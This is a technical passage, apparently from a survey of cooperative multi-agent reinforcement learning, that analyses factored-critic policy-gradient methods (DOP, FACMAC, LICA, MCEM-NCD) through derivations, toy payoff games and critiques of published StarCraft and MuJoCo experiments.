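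This critic also removes the noise completely, which does not help in this game. Under COMA, one in nine joint actions is (A, A), and each such sample strongly increases both agents' probability of choosing A. Enough of these samples close together could raise that probability above 3/8, the threshold above which A becomes the better choice. Under DOP with this critic, every sampled action makes A less likely.

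### Why the gradient is exact

The agreement is not special to this game. Fix a joint history τ, and suppose the critic minimises its squared error against the true Q_tot, with joint actions weighted by the current product policy. At the minimum, changing Q_i(τ, a_i) slightly cannot reduce the error, so the errors must average to zero over the teammates' actions for each a_i that the agent might choose:

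M_i(τ, a_i) = k_i(τ) · Q_i(τ, a_i) + Σ_{j≠i} k_j(τ) · E[ Q_j(τ, a_j) ] + b(τ).

The agents choose independently, so the teammates' average utilities are the same whatever agent i does. Everything after the first term on the right is thus a constant as far as agent i's action is concerned. Call it C_i(τ). Then

k_i(τ) · Q_i(τ, a_i) = M_i(τ, a_i) − C_i(τ).

The constant is a baseline, so it drops out of the expected gradient, and

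E[ ∇log π_i · k_i · Q_i ] = E[ ∇log π_i · M_i ] = E[ ∇log π_i · Q_tot ].

The last step holds because M_i is Q_tot averaged over the teammates' actions. The per-agent gradient equals the exact expected gradient, and any part of the team value that a sum cannot represent contributes zero to it on average. Relative overgeneralisation therefore remains, because anything that makes M_i misleading for a policy gradient with a perfect critic makes it equally misleading for DOP.

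Wang and colleagues prove this equality as a proposition in the published paper and take it as a guarantee of policy improvement. They give a second argument too, which needs less from the critic. It begins with the fact that the utilities preserve the order of the averages:

M_i(τ, a_i) ≥ M_i(τ, a_i′) if and only if Q_i(τ, a_i) ≥ Q_i(τ, a_i′).

From this they prove that a sufficiently small update does not lower the expected return, provided that actions with higher utilities get larger changes in probability, counting decreases as negative. The return changes by roughly the step size times the sum, over agents and actions, of each change in probability multiplied by the average M_i. Since the changes in probability add up to zero for each agent, this sum cannot be negative if larger changes go with larger values of M_i.

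This theorem is compatible with the failure to find (A, A) in the payoff game, because moving away from A raises the expected reward from −4.44 towards 0.

Both arguments replace TD learning, where the targets depend on the critic itself, with regression on the true action values, and both treat each joint history separately. The second argument also needs the condition on the order of the updates. This condition holds when the policy stores a separate probability for every action in every situation, but Wang and colleagues concede that it is too strong for policies in general. The proof also lets an agent's change in probability differ between joint histories, but a real actor's policy depends only on its own history, so it has to make the same change in every joint history where its own history is the same. Wang and colleagues do not discuss this difficulty.

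Their lemma on order preservation covers any strictly increasing mixing function, but the proof seems to fail for nonlinear ones. It cancels the slope of the mixing function from a sum over the teammates' actions. For a weighted sum, the slope is k_i in every term, but for a nonlinear function it can change with those actions. The argument therefore supports DOP but does not extend to QMIX-style critics.

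If the conditions above hold, a linear critic gets each utility correct up to a constant, however poor its fit. Wang, Deng and Ren object that in complicated tasks such a critic may divide Q_tot wrongly among the utilities and so harm the policies. This objection applies only when the conditions fail, and DOP violates one of them by design.

### The cost of old data

The equality requires joint actions to be weighted by the current policies, but half of DOP's critic loss comes from a buffer of old episodes. Tree backup corrects the targets for the change in policy, but not how often each joint action appears in the regression. These frequencies would hardly matter for an unrestricted critic, which could fit every joint action separately. But a linear critic has to trade off accuracy between joint actions, and the trade-off depends on how often each one appears.

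Suppose that in the payoff game both agents now play A half the time, while the buffer still holds data from uniform play. Against the current teammate, A is better than B by 4. A linear critic trained only on the buffer would rate A below B by 1.33 and move the actors in the wrong direction. With κ = 0.5, half the weight falls on fresh data, and the critic rates A above B by 1.48. Besides speeding up learning, the fresh episodes therefore keep the utilities roughly in line with the teammates' current behavior.

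Wang, Ren and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in Q-learning. They built a task with two agents and two states in which an additive critic, fitted repeatedly to uniformly random data, diverges to infinity from any starting point when γ is between 0.8 and 1. They prove that at least one stable solution with the optimal policy exists when the data come from agents that nearly always take their greedy actions. They also found that VDN learned poorly in StarCraft from stored data that other policies had generated.

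DOP should be less exposed to divergence than VDN because its targets average over actions instead of taking the maximum, as VDN's do. Under the current policies, a least-squares fit gets the average value right even when it gets the values of individual joint actions wrong. In the table above, the nine fitted values and the true payoffs have the same average, −4.44, but the largest fitted value is −3.56 and the largest true payoff is 8. A one-step tree-backup target uses only the average, so errors in individual fitted values at the next step would not affect it. Longer targets are less protected because they also include the critic's values for particular joint actions.

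### Continuous actions

For continuous actions DOP uses deterministic policies a_i = μ_i(τ_i), as MADDPG does. The critic needs no tree backup, since a deterministic policy has a single next action and there is nothing to average over. It minimises

( r + γ · Q_tot(τ′, μ(τ′)) − Q_tot(τ, a) )²

on transitions from a replay buffer, with slowly changing copies of the critic and the actors supplying the target. The actors follow

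g = E[ Σ_i k_i(τ) · ∇μ_i(τ_i) · ∂Q_i(τ, a_i)/∂a_i ], evaluated at a_i = μ_i(τ_i).

Here too the teammates' actions have disappeared, which gives deterministic actors the credit assignment that MADDPG lacks.

The justification is that a smooth function is approximately linear over a small region, and a linear function of the joint action is a sum of per-agent terms. If the gradient of Q_tot changes at a rate of at most L, then within a distance δ of the agents' current actions, a DOP critic can match Q_tot to within order Lδ² and match the gradients that the actors follow to within order Lδ.

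As before, a replay buffer causes trouble because it also contains actions far from the current ones. Suppose the team value is a_1 · a_2, so that agent 1's slope should be agent 2's current action. If the buffer holds independent actions that average c_1 and c_2, the best additive fit is c_2 · a_1 + c_1 · a_2 − c_1 · c_2. Agent 1 then follows the slope c_2, which is its teammate's average action in the buffer. MADDPG has the same problem in this example because it takes the teammates' actions from the buffer.

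### What the experiments tested

Wang and colleagues averaged their results over 12 training runs. They first built a one-step game to show the mismatch. Three agents each have 14 actions, and the team receives 10 if they choose actions 1, 5 and 9 respectively, and −10 otherwise. They trained DOP, COMA and MADDPG on this game for 10,000 steps. DOP's value estimates had a larger average error than those of COMA and MADDPG, whose critics are not decomposed, but its gradients varied far less and it achieved the highest return.

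So poor a critic is good enough here because it still ranks each agent's correct action first. Under uniform play, the right joint action comes up once in 2,744 tries. An agent that makes its own correct choice averages −9.90, against −10 for any other choice. The best additive fit values the winning joint action at −9.71, when it is worth 10. Even with an exact critic, COMA's advantage for a correct choice is zero unless both teammates are also right, which happens one time in 196, and then it is 18.6. DOP spreads the same expected signal evenly over all the samples.

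The game therefore isolates the effect of noise. Because every failure carries the same penalty, an agent never does worse by playing its part of the best joint action, and relative overgeneralisation cannot arise. In the payoff game, however, an agent that plays A alone is penalised, and the same property of the critic leads the agents away from the best outcome.

On SMAC, Wang and colleagues compared DOP with COMA and seven other methods, including VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and QPLEX, a Q-learning method whose critic can represent any team value that satisfies IGM. DOP performed best across six maps, and in 2021 they believed it was the first policy gradient method to beat the leading value-based methods on the benchmark. FACMAC, which uses a mixing-network critic, later outperformed DOP in tests by FACMAC's designers. DOP's published win rates come from evaluations in which each agent took its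 most probable action instead of sampling from its policy.

The ablations tell more about why DOP works:

| Variant | What changes | Result on the six maps |
|---|---|---|
| DOP | κ = 0.5 | Best overall |
| Off-policy DOP | κ = 1, old episodes only | Far better than κ = 0, but generally needs more samples than κ = 0.5 |
| On-policy DOP | κ = 0, fresh episodes only | Much weaker than either, but better than COMA |
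| Common tree backup | V_tot estimated from 200 sampled joint actions | Worsens as teams grow, falling below on-policy DOP |
| Regular critic with baseline | Monolithic critic, sampled average over all agents' actions as baseline | Better than COMA, worse than on-policy DOP |

Reusing old episodes accounts for much of DOP's lead, so the comparison with COMA mixes the effect of the factored critic with the effect of more data. The version with 200 samples shows that reuse depends on the factored critic. On MMM, the decomposed backup computes the exact average with about 200 terms, while 200 samples out of ten trillion joint actions give only a rough estimate.

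Comparing on-policy DOP with COMA best isolates the effect of factoring the critic. On so_many_baneling, COMA's policies deteriorated after 2 million steps, while on-policy DOP stayed stable. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the mismatch, reasoning that COMA's critic can represent more and should otherwise have done better. But COMA's critic is also harder to learn, which is how Su and colleagues explained COMA's weak results. The last row of the table fits either explanation. Averaging over all agents' actions gives a state-value baseline, much like that of the central critic that beat COMA in the VDAC experiments. Replacing COMA's baseline with this one helped here too, but less than factoring the critic did.

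The two continuous tasks come from the multi-agent particle environments. In Aggregation, five agents must gather at one landmark. They receive 10 if all of them reach it and −10 if they have not after 25 steps. MADDPG and MAAC, a method whose critic uses attention to weigh information about the other agents, found successful arrangements and then lost them, while DOP converged and stayed there. In Mill, ten agents push a millstone clockwise or counterclockwise. The team earns 3 per step once the stone turns faster than 30, and it gains a further 10 if the speed exceeds 100 within ten steps or loses 10 otherwise. DOP outperformed both other methods, and its utilities for clockwise pushes rose well above those for counterclockwise ones.

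Neither task is much of a test for the linear critic. In Mill, each agent's push adds to the speed almost regardless of the others, so the team value is already close to a sum. In Aggregation, as in the 14-action game, an agent that reaches the landmark alone is no worse off than one that stays away.

The appendix of the DOP paper includes a task called Hallway, in which two agents start at random distances of one to four steps from a goal and see only their own positions. They win if they reach the goal at the same moment, but if one arrives first, the episode ends with no reward. DOP won 25% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agents not knowing each other's positions, and letting them communicate largely solved the problem.

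However, the agents could win every time without communicating. Each could walk up to the goal, wait, and step in on the fourth move, since it can count the moves from its own history. Two agents that walk straight in win 25% of the time, because their starting distances match in 4 cases out of 16. If only one of them waits until the fourth move, they still win 25% of the time. Neither agent gains by being the first to wait, so a gradient that averages over the teammate's current behaviour does not push it towards waiting.

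## Mixing-network critics with a gradient through the joint action

DOP's linear critic cannot represent how one agent's best action depends on what its teammates do. *FACMAC: Factored Multi-Agent Centralised Policy Gradients* (Peng, Rashid and colleagues, NeurIPS 2021) combines the agents' utilities with a nonlinear mixing network like QMIX's and trains deterministic actors like MADDPG's. Peng, Rashid and colleagues claim that a factored critic is easier to learn than a monolithic one in large teams, and that a "centralised" policy gradient improves the joint action as a whole. Their experiments support the first claim well. The new gradient also helps, but the chain rule gives a different reason from theirs.

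### A critic that nobody has to maximise

Each agent has an actor, a deterministic policy a_i = μ_i(τ_i), and a utility Q_i(τ_i, a_i). In DOP's StarCraft experiments the utilities take in the full state, but here they take only the agent's own observations and action. The mixing network g then brings in the state:

Q_tot(τ, a, s) = g(s, Q_1(τ_1, a_1), …, Q_n(τ_n, a_n)).

The whole team shares this critic, whereas MADDPG trains a separate one for each agent. The critic learns from a replay buffer by minimising

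( y − Q_tot(τ, a, s) )², where y = r + γ · Q_tot⁻(τ′, μ⁻(τ′), s′).

The minus signs mark target networks, the slowly changing copies of the actors, the utilities and the mixing network.

Like VDAC, FACMAC does not need IGM, because nobody has to maximise Q_tot. The target actors replace the maximum in QMIX's target, and the actors choose what to do. The mixing network can therefore take any form. After training, the agents keep only their actors. Peng and colleagues tried four forms:

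| Variant | How it combines the utilities |
|---|---|
| FACMAC-vdn | A plain sum, as in VDN |
| FACMAC-vdn-s | A sum plus a bias that depends on the state |
| FACMAC | A mixing network with non-negative weights, as in QMIX |
| FACMAC-nonmonotonic | A similar network whose weights can take either sign |

*FACMAC: Factored Multi-Agent Centralised Policy Gradients* describes the nonmonotonic version of its critic as having "full representational capacity". This is right in principle for discrete actions, because each agent's utility can give every action its own number and a large enough mixing network can map any combination of those numbers to the right value. The claim fails for continuous actions with more than one dimension. Suppose two agents each choose a velocity in the plane and the team value is the dot product of the two velocities. Each utility reduces a velocity to a single number,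 and any continuous function that does this gives some different velocities the same number. The mixing network can't distinguish those velocities, even though they can lead to different team values.

In a 2019 Oxford master's thesis, Marilena Bescuca had already given COMA a monotonically factored critic, but saw limited gains on SMAC. Peng and colleagues attribute this to COMA's inability to learn from old data.

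### What the centralised gradient amounts to

Peng and colleagues see two faults in MADDPG's gradient. Each agent improves its own action on the assumption that the others' actions are fixed, so the team can settle where no agent gains by changing alone. The teammates' actions also come from the replay buffer and may be far from what the teammates would do now, which invites relative overgeneralisation. Their centralised gradient is

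∇J = E[ ∇μ(τ) · ∇_a Q_tot(τ, a, s) ], evaluated at a = (μ_1(τ_1), …, μ_n(τ_n)),

where μ stands for all the actors together. The histories and states still come from the buffer, but every action comes from a current policy.

The term ∇_a Q_tot is a list of partial derivatives, one for each agent's action. Since actor i produces only a_i, the chain rule gives

∇J = E[ Σ_i ∇μ_i(τ_i) · ∂Q_tot/∂a_i ], evaluated at the same joint action.

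By definition, each partial derivative in the centralised gradient holds the other agents' actions fixed, as MADDPG's gradient does. If every agent has its own actor network, agent i's update is the i-th term of the sum. If all agents share one network, as in Peng and colleagues' experiments, the terms add up, but they would do so under MADDPG's gradient too. The two gradients differ only in the joint action at which the derivatives are evaluated. CleanMARL's *Factored Multi-Agent Centralised Policy Gradients*, the documentation of an independent implementation, writes the actor update as a derivative for one agent at all agents' current actions. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) likewise describes the difference from MADDPG's actor update as where the teammates' actions come from.

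Earlier papers had already made this change. MAAC, introduced in *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Iqbal and Sha, 2018), draws all agents' actions from their current policies to avoid overgeneralisation. *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020) then applied this change to MADDPG.

A second use of the chain rule, this time inside the critic, shows what each actor learns from:

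∂Q_tot/∂a_i = (∂g/∂Q_i) · (∂Q_i/∂a_i).

The factor ∂Q_i/∂a_i depends only on agent i's own history and action, so teammates can affect the update only through ∂g/∂Q_i. In a plain sum, ∂g/∂Q_i is always 1, so the update does not depend on the teammates' actions, as is also the case in DOP. Peng and colleagues note that the centralised gradient for a plain sum is the same as the per-agent one.

In a monotonic mixing network ∂g/∂Q_i is never negative. For any given history, agent i therefore moves towards actions with a higher Q_i, whatever its teammates do. They can change the size of its step and even shrink it to nothing, but they cannot turn it around. Peng and colleagues' mixing network has one hidden layer, for which

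∂g/∂Q_i = Σ_h |v_h(s)| · ELU′(z_h) · |w_ih(s)|.

Here w_ih and v_h are the weights into and out of hidden unit h, and z_h is the unit's input, which rises with every agent's utility. The ELU activation has slope 1 where z_h is positive and e^z_h where it is negative. Suppose there is only one hidden unit, and a teammate's bad action lowers its input from 0.5 to −2. The slope falls from 1 to 0.14, and agent i's update shrinks to about a seventh, although agent i has done nothing differently. The argument that nonlinear critics bring back the centralised-decentralised mismatch is based on this effect.

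A nonmonotonic mixing network can reverse the direction of an agent's policy gradient. Suppose the team value is again a_1 · a_2, each utility is the agent's action, and the mixing network multiplies the utilities. Then ∂g/∂Q_1 = a_2, so agent 1 correctly raises its action when agent 2's is positive and lowers it when agent 2's is negative. With replayed actions, however, agent 1 would still follow the average of agent 2's past actions, as it did with DOP's linear fit, even though the critic is now exact.

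### The narrow path

To show that the centralised gradient coordinates agents better, Peng and colleagues built a continuous matrix game in which two agents each choose a number once. The reward gradually increases along a narrow path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and everywhere else the agents receive a small penalty that grows with distance from the origin. The original MADDPG quickly got stuck in a local optimum and was still there after 200,000 steps. MADDPG with the centralised gradient reliably found the best joint action.

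They argue that each agent's gradient is zero at the origin because changing that agent's action alone brings no improvement. The centralised gradient also accounts for changing the actions together, so it can follow the diagonal path to improvement.

This cannot be right for a differentiable critic. The slope of such a critic along the diagonal is, up to a constant, the sum of its slopes along the two axes:

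d/dt Q_tot(t, t) = ∂Q_tot/∂a_1 + ∂Q_tot/∂a_2.

If both terms on the right are zero, the slope along the diagonal is also zero. A surface can be flat along both axes and still slope upwards along the diagonal only at a kink or a break, where it has no gradient for either method to compute.

Whether teammates' actions are current or replayed can explain the difference instead. A smooth version of the game shows how. Let both actions lie between −1 and 1, and let the team value be

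Q_tot = 3a_1a_2 − a_1² − a_2².

The best joint actions are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), each worth 1. At the origin, neither agent gains by moving alone and both gradients are zero, so the centralised gradient cannot move the agents from that point. Suppose they start slightly away from it, at (0.1, 0.1). Agent 1's slope is 3a_2 − 2a_1. With agent 2's current action, this is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so agent 1 moves up, agent 2 does the same, and they climb to (1, 1). If agent 2's actions instead come from a buffer where they average zero, agent 1's slope averages −0.2 and it returns to the origin. In both cases the critic is exact and each agent follows only its own partial derivative, so the difference comes entirely from which teammate actions are used to compute the gradient.

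In the game with the narrow path, the learned critic's smoothing probably helps as well. The agents can only discover the path if it has some width, and a neural network trained on limited samples tends to blur its edges. This gives the critic an upward slope near the current joint action for the actors to follow. But most of a teammate's replayed actions land off the path, where agent 1's slope points back towards the origin. Smoothing and using current actions therefore probably work together, and the experiment does not separate their effects. One way to separate them would be to train the actors on the exact reward function instead of the learned critic.

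Using current actions does not always fix poor coordination. *Recursive Reasoning Graph for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that it can lead to relative overgeneralisation, and that learning can oscillate because all the agents adapt at once. In the payoff table discussed earlier, for example, the teammates' current behaviour drives the agents away from the best joint action. With deterministic actors, the gradient depends only on the critic's slope at the current joint action, so a better peak elsewhere has no effect on it.

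The standard, monotonic FACMAC also failed the narrow-path game, despite its centralised gradient. Agent 1 should play high if agent 2 plays high and stay near zero if agent 2 does, and no monotonic combination of utilities can represent this preference. FACMAC-nonmonotonic solved the game. Peng and colleagues cite this as evidence that nonmonotonic critics can solve tasks that monolithic ones cannot, but MADDPG, which has a monolithic critic, also solved the game once they gave it current actions.

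### Discrete actions

A gradient that passes through the actions needs actions that can change smoothly. For discrete choices, FACMAC uses a technique called Gumbel-Softmax. The actor outputs a probability for each action, and the algorithm adds independent random noise G_k, from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each one. The action with the highest total is then an exact sample from the policy. Picking the highest is not differentiable, so a softmax takes its place:

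x_i(k) = exp( log π_i(k) + G_k ) / Σ_m exp( log π_i(m) + G_m ).

The vector x_i puts most of its weight on the action likely to be chosen but varies smoothly with the probabilities. In the "straight-through" form that FACMAC uses, the critic receives the discrete action, and the backward pass treats it as though it had been x_i. The resulting gradient is approximate. The critic is trained on actions that agents took, so its training does not determine its slope between actions. CleanMARL instead gives the critic the smooth vector when training the actors, which its developers recommend for better results.

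LICA, which appeared a year before FACMAC, sends action probabilities straight into the critic. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Implicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, dispense with utilities altogether. Their critic is a mixing network that takes the agents' action vectors as input, with weights that a hypernetwork computes from the state and that can have either sign. They argue that this multiplies the state into the actors' gradient, whereas an ordinary network that takes state and actions side by side only adds the two together in its first layer. Agent i's actor follows

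∂Q_tot(s, π_1, …, π_n)/∂π_i · ∂π_i/∂θ_i,

plus a term that rewards randomness in its choices. If the critic were linear in each agent's action vector, putting in probabilities would give exactly the expected team value. A nonlinear critic gives only an approximation, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that theirs sees nothing but probabilities of 0 and 1 in its own training. The actors still often learned faster and more stably this way than with Gumbel-Softmax samples.

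Peng and colleagues write that LICA uses a naive version of MADDPG's gradient and so shares its problems. That description doesn't fit the formula above, which puts every agent's current policy into the critic. LICA also trains on fresh episodes, so it has no buffer of old actions.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate LICA's credit assignment with two vehicles at a junction, which earn a reward of 1 if exactly one of them passes and 0 otherwise. They point out that COMA's advantages average to zero when each vehicle passes with probability 1/2. Any exact gradient, including LICA's, is also zero at that point. If the vehicles pass with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to p is 1 − 2q, which is zero when q = 1/2. LICA did converge quickly from 20,000 random starting points, but this is more likely a sign of less noisy updates than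 of better credit assignment.

LICA outperformed COMA, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN on six SMAC maps, most clearly on the two hardest, after 64 million training steps. Replacing its critic with an ordinary network gave poor results on 5m_vs_6m, the one map where Zhou and colleagues tried this. Peng and colleagues did not include LICA among their baselines.

### Results on particle tasks, robots and StarCraft

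In Continuous Predator-Prey, a variant of a multi-agent particle environment, slow predators chase faster prey that follow a fixed rule. The team earns a reward of 10 whenever a predator touches a prey. Each predator sees the others only about 60% of the time. Peng and colleagues ran teams of three, six and nine predators against one, two and three prey, with five training runs per method. FACMAC earned more than MADDPG and learned faster in all three settings, and MADDPG did poorly with six or nine predators. In an earlier version of the paper, Peng and colleagues explain that MADDPG's predators spent most of their time chasing one another.

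Peng and colleagues attribute MADDPG's failure here to its monolithic critic, whose input grows with every agent, and this seems the better explanation. Stale actions are probably not the main reason, because MADDPG did poorly with the larger teams in both versions of the paper, despite very different replay buffers. The earlier version reports a buffer of a million transitions, half of the training run, and the final version reports one of 5,000, or about 200 episodes.

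Because the particle tasks are so simple, they also created Multi-Agent MuJoCo. It divides the joints of each simulated robot in MuJoCo, a standard single-agent physics benchmark, among several agents. In "2-Agent HalfCheetah [2x3]", for example, two agents control three joints each. The action for each joint is a number between −1 and 1. A parameter k sets how far along the body an agent can sense. The team receives the reward from the single-agent task, usually for moving forwards. The agents are physically connected, so they must coordinate constantly, but they don't have to find one another first. The partitions are still used. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) reports tests on ant_4x2 and halfcheetah_6x1 from the MABrax suite, whose names match two of the Multi-Agent MuJoCo partitions.

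Peng and colleagues used three of these tasks: a humanoid that walks, a humanoid that stands up, and a swimmer with ten agents. They set k to 0, so that each agent sensed only its own body parts, and ran each method seven times. FACMAC did significantly better than MADDPG on all three. The gap was widest on the swimmer, which has the most agents.

They also compared FACMAC with COMIX, a version of QMIX for continuous actions. To choose an action, a COMIX agent draws 64 candidates from a normal distribution, fits a new distribution to the six with the highest utility, and samples again. FACMAC and COMIX performed about equally on the particle and robot tasks, and Peng and colleagues conclude that the factorisation mattered more on these tasks than the rest of the algorithm. This is unsurprising given the chain rule, because both methods use the same kind of critic and have each agent look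 for the action that maximises its own utility. FACMAC agents do this by following a gradient and COMIX agents by sampling.

The SMAC comparison covered six maps, with five runs per method and the median win rate as the measure:

| Compared with | FACMAC's result |
|---|---|
| COMA, a central state-value critic, VDAC-mix and DOP | Significantly better on all six maps |
| MADDPG | Significantly better on four, similar on two |
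| QMIX and QPLEX | Significantly better on four, competitive overall |

On bane_vs_bane, where the team has 24 units, FACMAC quickly reached a 100% win rate, while QMIX struggled to find the best policy within 2 million steps. On MMM2 and 27m_vs_30m, both in SMAC's hardest category, FACMAC learned to win consistently, while MADDPG learned nothing useful.

FACMAC and QMIX use the same factorisation, so something else must explain the performance gap between them. Peng and colleagues attribute it to the convergence advantages of policy gradients. But the two methods also explore differently, and only QMIX's targets contain a maximum. On MMM2, Peng and colleagues also gave FACMAC and MADDPG more random exploration early in training because it improved the results, while the other methods kept the settings their designers had tuned for SMAC.

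FACMAC outperformed DOP, which had claimed to be the leading policy gradient method on this benchmark. This does not show that a nonlinear critic was the reason, because the two methods also differ in their utilities' inputs and in how their actors learn. Comparing FACMAC with its additive variants, FACMAC-vdn and FACMAC-vdn-s, is a better test. FACMAC-vdn-s, which adds a state bias to the sum, has a critic close to DOP's. FACMAC was noticeably more stable than both variants across the maps and significantly better on MMM2. FACMAC-vdn also did drastically worse than FACMAC on the walking humanoid and the ten-agent swimmer, but it did better than FACMAC in Continuous Predator-Prey as the team grew. In that task, a touch by any predator earns the reward, so summing the utilities may lose little.

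### Factoring, current actions and monotonicity

Peng and colleagues separated the effects of the critic and the gradient by training both MADDPG and FACMAC with each kind of gradient. When both methods used teammates' actions from the replay buffer, the factored critic did significantly better than the monolithic one on both StarCraft maps tested, 2c_vs_64zg and MMM2, so factoring helps by itself. It helps even on 2c_vs_64zg, which has only two agents, though each has many actions to choose from because there are 64 enemies to attack.

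The centralised gradient significantly improved MADDPG on 2c_vs_64zg but did not help on MMM2, where MADDPG learned nothing useful with either gradient. A better gradient helps little if the critic is poor. With FACMAC's factored critic, the centralised gradient significantly improved performance on MMM2 and reduced variation between runs on 2c_vs_64zg. On the swimmer task, it made no difference with two agents but significantly improved FACMAC with ten.

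For a given critic and history, FACMAC's update moves agent i's action in the same direction whether it uses teammates' replayed or current actions, because the critic is monotonic and each utility depends only on its own agent. The choice affects only the factor ∂g/∂Q_i, which scales the step, so these gains cannot have come from better directions. Step size can still matter because all agents share one actor network, and a change that improves its choice after one history may worsen its choice after another. Larger steps give a history more weight. With replayed actions, those weights depend on what teammates used to do, and more teammates leave more room for error. This would explain the difference between two and ten agents on the swimmer, though Peng and colleagues did not test it.

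To test the effect of monotonicity, Peng and colleagues changed the predator-prey task so that an agent's best action depends on its teammates. The team receives a reward of 10 when a predator touches the prey with a teammate close by, and −1 when a predator touches it alone. FACMAC and MADDPG learned nothing useful, while FACMAC-nonmonotonic learned to catch the prey. The penalty is mild: leaving later rewards aside, touching the prey has a positive expected reward if the chance of having a teammate nearby is above 1/11, far below the threshold of 3/8 in the payoff table. The task therefore tests what the critic can represent more than it tests relative overgeneralisation. MADDPG's critic has no constraint on what it can represent, so its failure must have another cause. The version tested here was the original MADDPG, which uses replayed actions and had also failed on the narrow path.

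FACMAC-nonmonotonic, which drops the monotonicity constraint on the mixing network, performed similarly to FACMAC on the original predator-prey task with three agents and on the easy StarCraft maps. On the harder maps it was significantly worse, although its mixing network can represent everything the monotonic one can. Peng and colleagues suggest that an unconstrained critic is harder to learn, and expect it to be useful mainly where the task itself is nonmonotonic.

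## Separate learning signals from a nonlinear critic

In November 2025, Wang, Deng and Ren described a general trade-off between linear critics, such as DOP's, and nonlinear ones, such as FACMAC's mixing network. A linear critic allows per-agent gradients but can represent fewer value functions than a nonlinear critic, which needs a centralised gradient and so brings back the centralised-decentralised mismatch. Their method is one of several attempts to give agents separate learning signals without a linear critic.

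### How far the trade-off holds

For discrete actions, Wang, Deng and Ren write the centralised gradient as

∇J = E[ Σ_i ∇log π_i(a_i | τ_i) · Q_tot(τ, a) ].

This is a score-function update, named after the score, ∇log π. In a single sample, one agent's bad action can push the other agents' updates in the wrong direction. As with VDAC's shared advantage, this adds noise to those updates but doesn't change their average direction.

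Lyu and colleagues prove that, with exact values, a critic that takes in every agent's history and action gives an agent's gradient at least as much variance as a critic that takes in only that agent's. They trace the extra variance to teammates' actions and histories. Neither source depends on whether the critic is linear, so DOP would have the same noise if it multiplied every agent's score by the full Q_tot. By using Q_i instead, DOP removes the noise caused by teammates' actions, but its utilities still vary with the joint history.

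A nonlinear critic can also give each agent its own learning signal. COMA's counterfactual baseline works with any critic, and with a mixing network it takes only one evaluation per agent and action. If the network is monotonic, the action with agent i's highest utility never gets a negative advantage, because switching to it cannot lower Q_tot, whatever the teammates did. With a linear critic, computing the exact average over the teammates' actions also takes little compute, and DOP relies on this average.

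The formula also doesn't describe FACMAC, whose gradient passes through the mixing network. By the earlier chain-rule derivation, if that network is monotonic, teammates can change the size of an agent's step but not its direction. VDAC doesn't fit the trade-off either, since it gives all agents the same advantage even when its critic is a plain sum. *TeamFlowRL* (2026), which trains policies that produce actions by gradually removing noise, also gives one team advantage to every active agent.

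Reducing noise does not help when the average itself is misleading. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, give an example with two agents that earn 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b and 0 otherwise. If they choose a with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is

J = 1 − p − q + 3pq,

and its slope in p is 3q − 1. When both probabilities start below 1/3, the exact gradient takes the agents to (b, b), and they earn 1 instead of 2.

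### Learning from the best sampled joint actions

MCEM-NCD (Wang, Deng and Ren) avoids averaging over everything the teammates do. It builds on the cross-entropy method, a search procedure that draws candidates from a distribution, keeps the best ones and shifts the distribution towards them. *Actor-Expert* (Lim, Joseph and colleagues, 2018) adapted this procedure to train a single agent's policy. Its actor gradually concentrates on the actions with the highest learned value in each state. It doesn't need the gradient of the value with respect to the action, so it can handle a value function with several peaks.

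MCEM-NCD does the same with joint actions. For each joint history τ from the replay buffer, it samples joint actions from the agents' policies, computes Q_tot for each with a QMIX-style critic, and keeps the top fraction 1 − ρ. The default is 10 samples with ρ = 0.8 for discrete actions and 20 samples with ρ = 0.9 for continuous ones, so two joint actions survive in either case. The actors then follow

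g = E[ Σ_{a in I(τ)} Σ_i ∇log π_i(a_i | τ_i) ],

where I(τ) is the set of joint actions kept. Q_tot decides which joint actions get in but does not weight them. A joint action that one agent has spoiled usually drops out, so it doesn't count against the others.

Each agent has a main policy, which follows the update above, and a proposal policy, which supplies the samples. The proposal policy's update includes an entropy bonus that keeps the search broad.

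The critic learns from old episodes, as DOP's does. But a nonlinear critic cannot cheaply average the next value over all joint actions, so MCEM-NCD draws one next joint action a′ from the current policies, as in the algorithm Sarsa. Its k-step target is

y = Q_tot(0) + Σ_{t=0}^{k−1} γ^t · C_t · [ r_t + γ · Q_tot(τ_{t+1}, a′_{t+1}) − Q_tot(t) ].

C_0 is 1, and each later C_t is the product, over steps 1 to t, of

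λ · min(1, π(a_j | τ_j) / β(a_j | τ_j)),

where β is the joint policy that recorded the episode. This correction, called Retrace, cuts off the probability ratios at 1 so that their product cannot explode. It also preserves more of the later rewards than tree backup. Suppose five agents each took a recorded action with probability 0.8 and would now take it with probability 0.7. With λ = 1, three such steps reduce the weight to 0.13 under Retrace and to 0.005 under tree backup.

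In the payoff game, (A, A) gives a reward of 8, a lone A gives −12 and every other joint action gives 0. Selection could succeed here where the policy gradient fails. If both agents choose uniformly among their three actions, ten samples include (A, A) with probability 1 − (8/9)^10, or about 69%. If the critic were exact, (A, A) would make up about half of the joint actions kept. Each agent would then raise its probability of A from 1/3 towards 1/2. Once that probability passes 3/8, A is the better choice even without selection.

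But MCEM-NCD selects with a monotonic critic. The monotonic critic that QMIX learned on this game valued every cell containing A at about −8. With those values, neither surviving joint action would contain A about 97% of the time, and selection would drive the agents away from (A, A) faster than the policy gradient does. The other monotonic fit described earlier, which gives 8 to (A, A) and −6 to every other cell, would drive them toward (A, A) instead. MCEM-NCD's success on this game would therefore depend on which fit its critic learned.

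Wang, Deng and Ren did not test the game, but *Learning Explicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports results for FACMAC's monotonic critic on a harder version. In that version, the reward is 15 for (A, A), still −12 for a lone A, and 10 for the other four cells. FACMAC's critic valued (A, A) at −11.5, as low as the worst cells. Selecting the joint actions that this critic rates highest would therefore never favour (A, A), the optimal joint action.

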